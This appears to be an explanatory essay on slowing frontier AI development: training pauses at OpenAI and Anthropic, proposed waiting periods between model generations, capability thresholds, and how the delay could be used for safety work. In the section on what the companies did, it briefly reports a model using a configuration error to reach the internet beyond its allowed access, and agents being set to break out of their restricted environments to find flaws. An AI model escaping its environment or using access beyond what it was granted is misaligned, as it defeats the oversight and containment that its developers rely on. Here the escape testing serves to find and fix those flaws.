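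In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argues that even two years would be too short, because making the risk very small would take many years even with AI speeding up safety research. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing to it. Both men accept that China limits what America can do alone, but they disagree about how much time alignment needs, which nobody can reliably measure.

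### What the companies did by themselves

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, which lasted less than a month, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses in a separate review and hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs.

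Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Pausing releases protects the public from misuse of those models, but it doesn't stop a company from using them internally to build the next ones.

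Lifland's modelling suggests that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. According to UA.News, Amodei says smaller internal experiments will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. They may be describing different delays, since a particular model can arrive weeks late while the research that leads to later models loses only days.

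Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. The blog's author still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the discussion below *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic would have been refining other models at that point in its normal cycle anyway. Another thought the transfer of researchers to safety work showed that this was more than a delay.

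Evaluators inside the company could settle such questions if they had the same access as ordinary employees. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this access in September, but thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully provided it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

### Waiting periods and capability thresholds

Amodei's more promising idea is a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to build a stronger one. He wants the law to set it at 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day version, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

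The rule has more effect as AI development speeds up. A 14-day wait adds about 12% to the development time of a model generation that takes four months to build, but doubles it for one that takes two weeks. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year if work on each could start only after the wait for the previous one ended. The real effect is smaller because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

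Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and for the longer wait he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Still, in Lifland's model, the 14-day wait would gain more time than Anthropic's six-week training delay.

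Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety and security work, so alignment researchers can use the new model two weeks before capabilities researchers can. This is an unusually direct form of differential technological development. The rule's weakness is that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. For example, a team that improves an agent's ability to run long alignment experiments would probably make it better at capabilities experiments too.

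OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor what a model does.

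OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions lower it. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so they would need to agree on a test before a common limit could be set.

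Thresholds would give companies a commercial reason to spend on safety research, because companies couldn't advance without it. But thresholds would also reward arguments that merely persuade the regulator. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power companies may use for AI research, because judging whether safeguards are adequate involves too many contested decisions. Inspectors would have to count chips and find out what people use them for, which should be easier than judging whether a model is safe. But the limit would not by itself give companies a reason to make their models safer.

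### What would people do with the extra time?

A delay helps only if someone uses it to work on the problems. If a company had 10,000 research agents and assigned 6% of them to safety, a six-week delay would give it 3,600 agent-weeks of safety research. That percentage is about the share of research computing power that Anthropic gave safety work in one week of July 2026. If the company assigned half its agents to safety for those six weeks, it would get 30,000 agent-weeks, as much as it would otherwise get in 50 weeks. People would have far more work to check, so some of the gain would depend on having enough reviewers.

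A ban on all advanced AI development could delay the help. Forethought objects that many plans for an international AI project would hold back forecasting and negotiation tools along with dangerous systems. Its own plan would limit only the most dangerous training and would pay developers to build the useful tools.

Even if training slows, employers can still replace staff with models already on the market. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, and had planned to start training the next one that month. Slower training can therefore gain time for alignment research without gaining any for people whose influence depends on their jobs.

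Some studies have to run for a set period, such as a year of interviews with workers whose employer is automating their jobs. A six-week delay or a 90-day wait is too short for that. Researchers who want the results in time would have to start now, without waiting for governments to agree on a slowdown.
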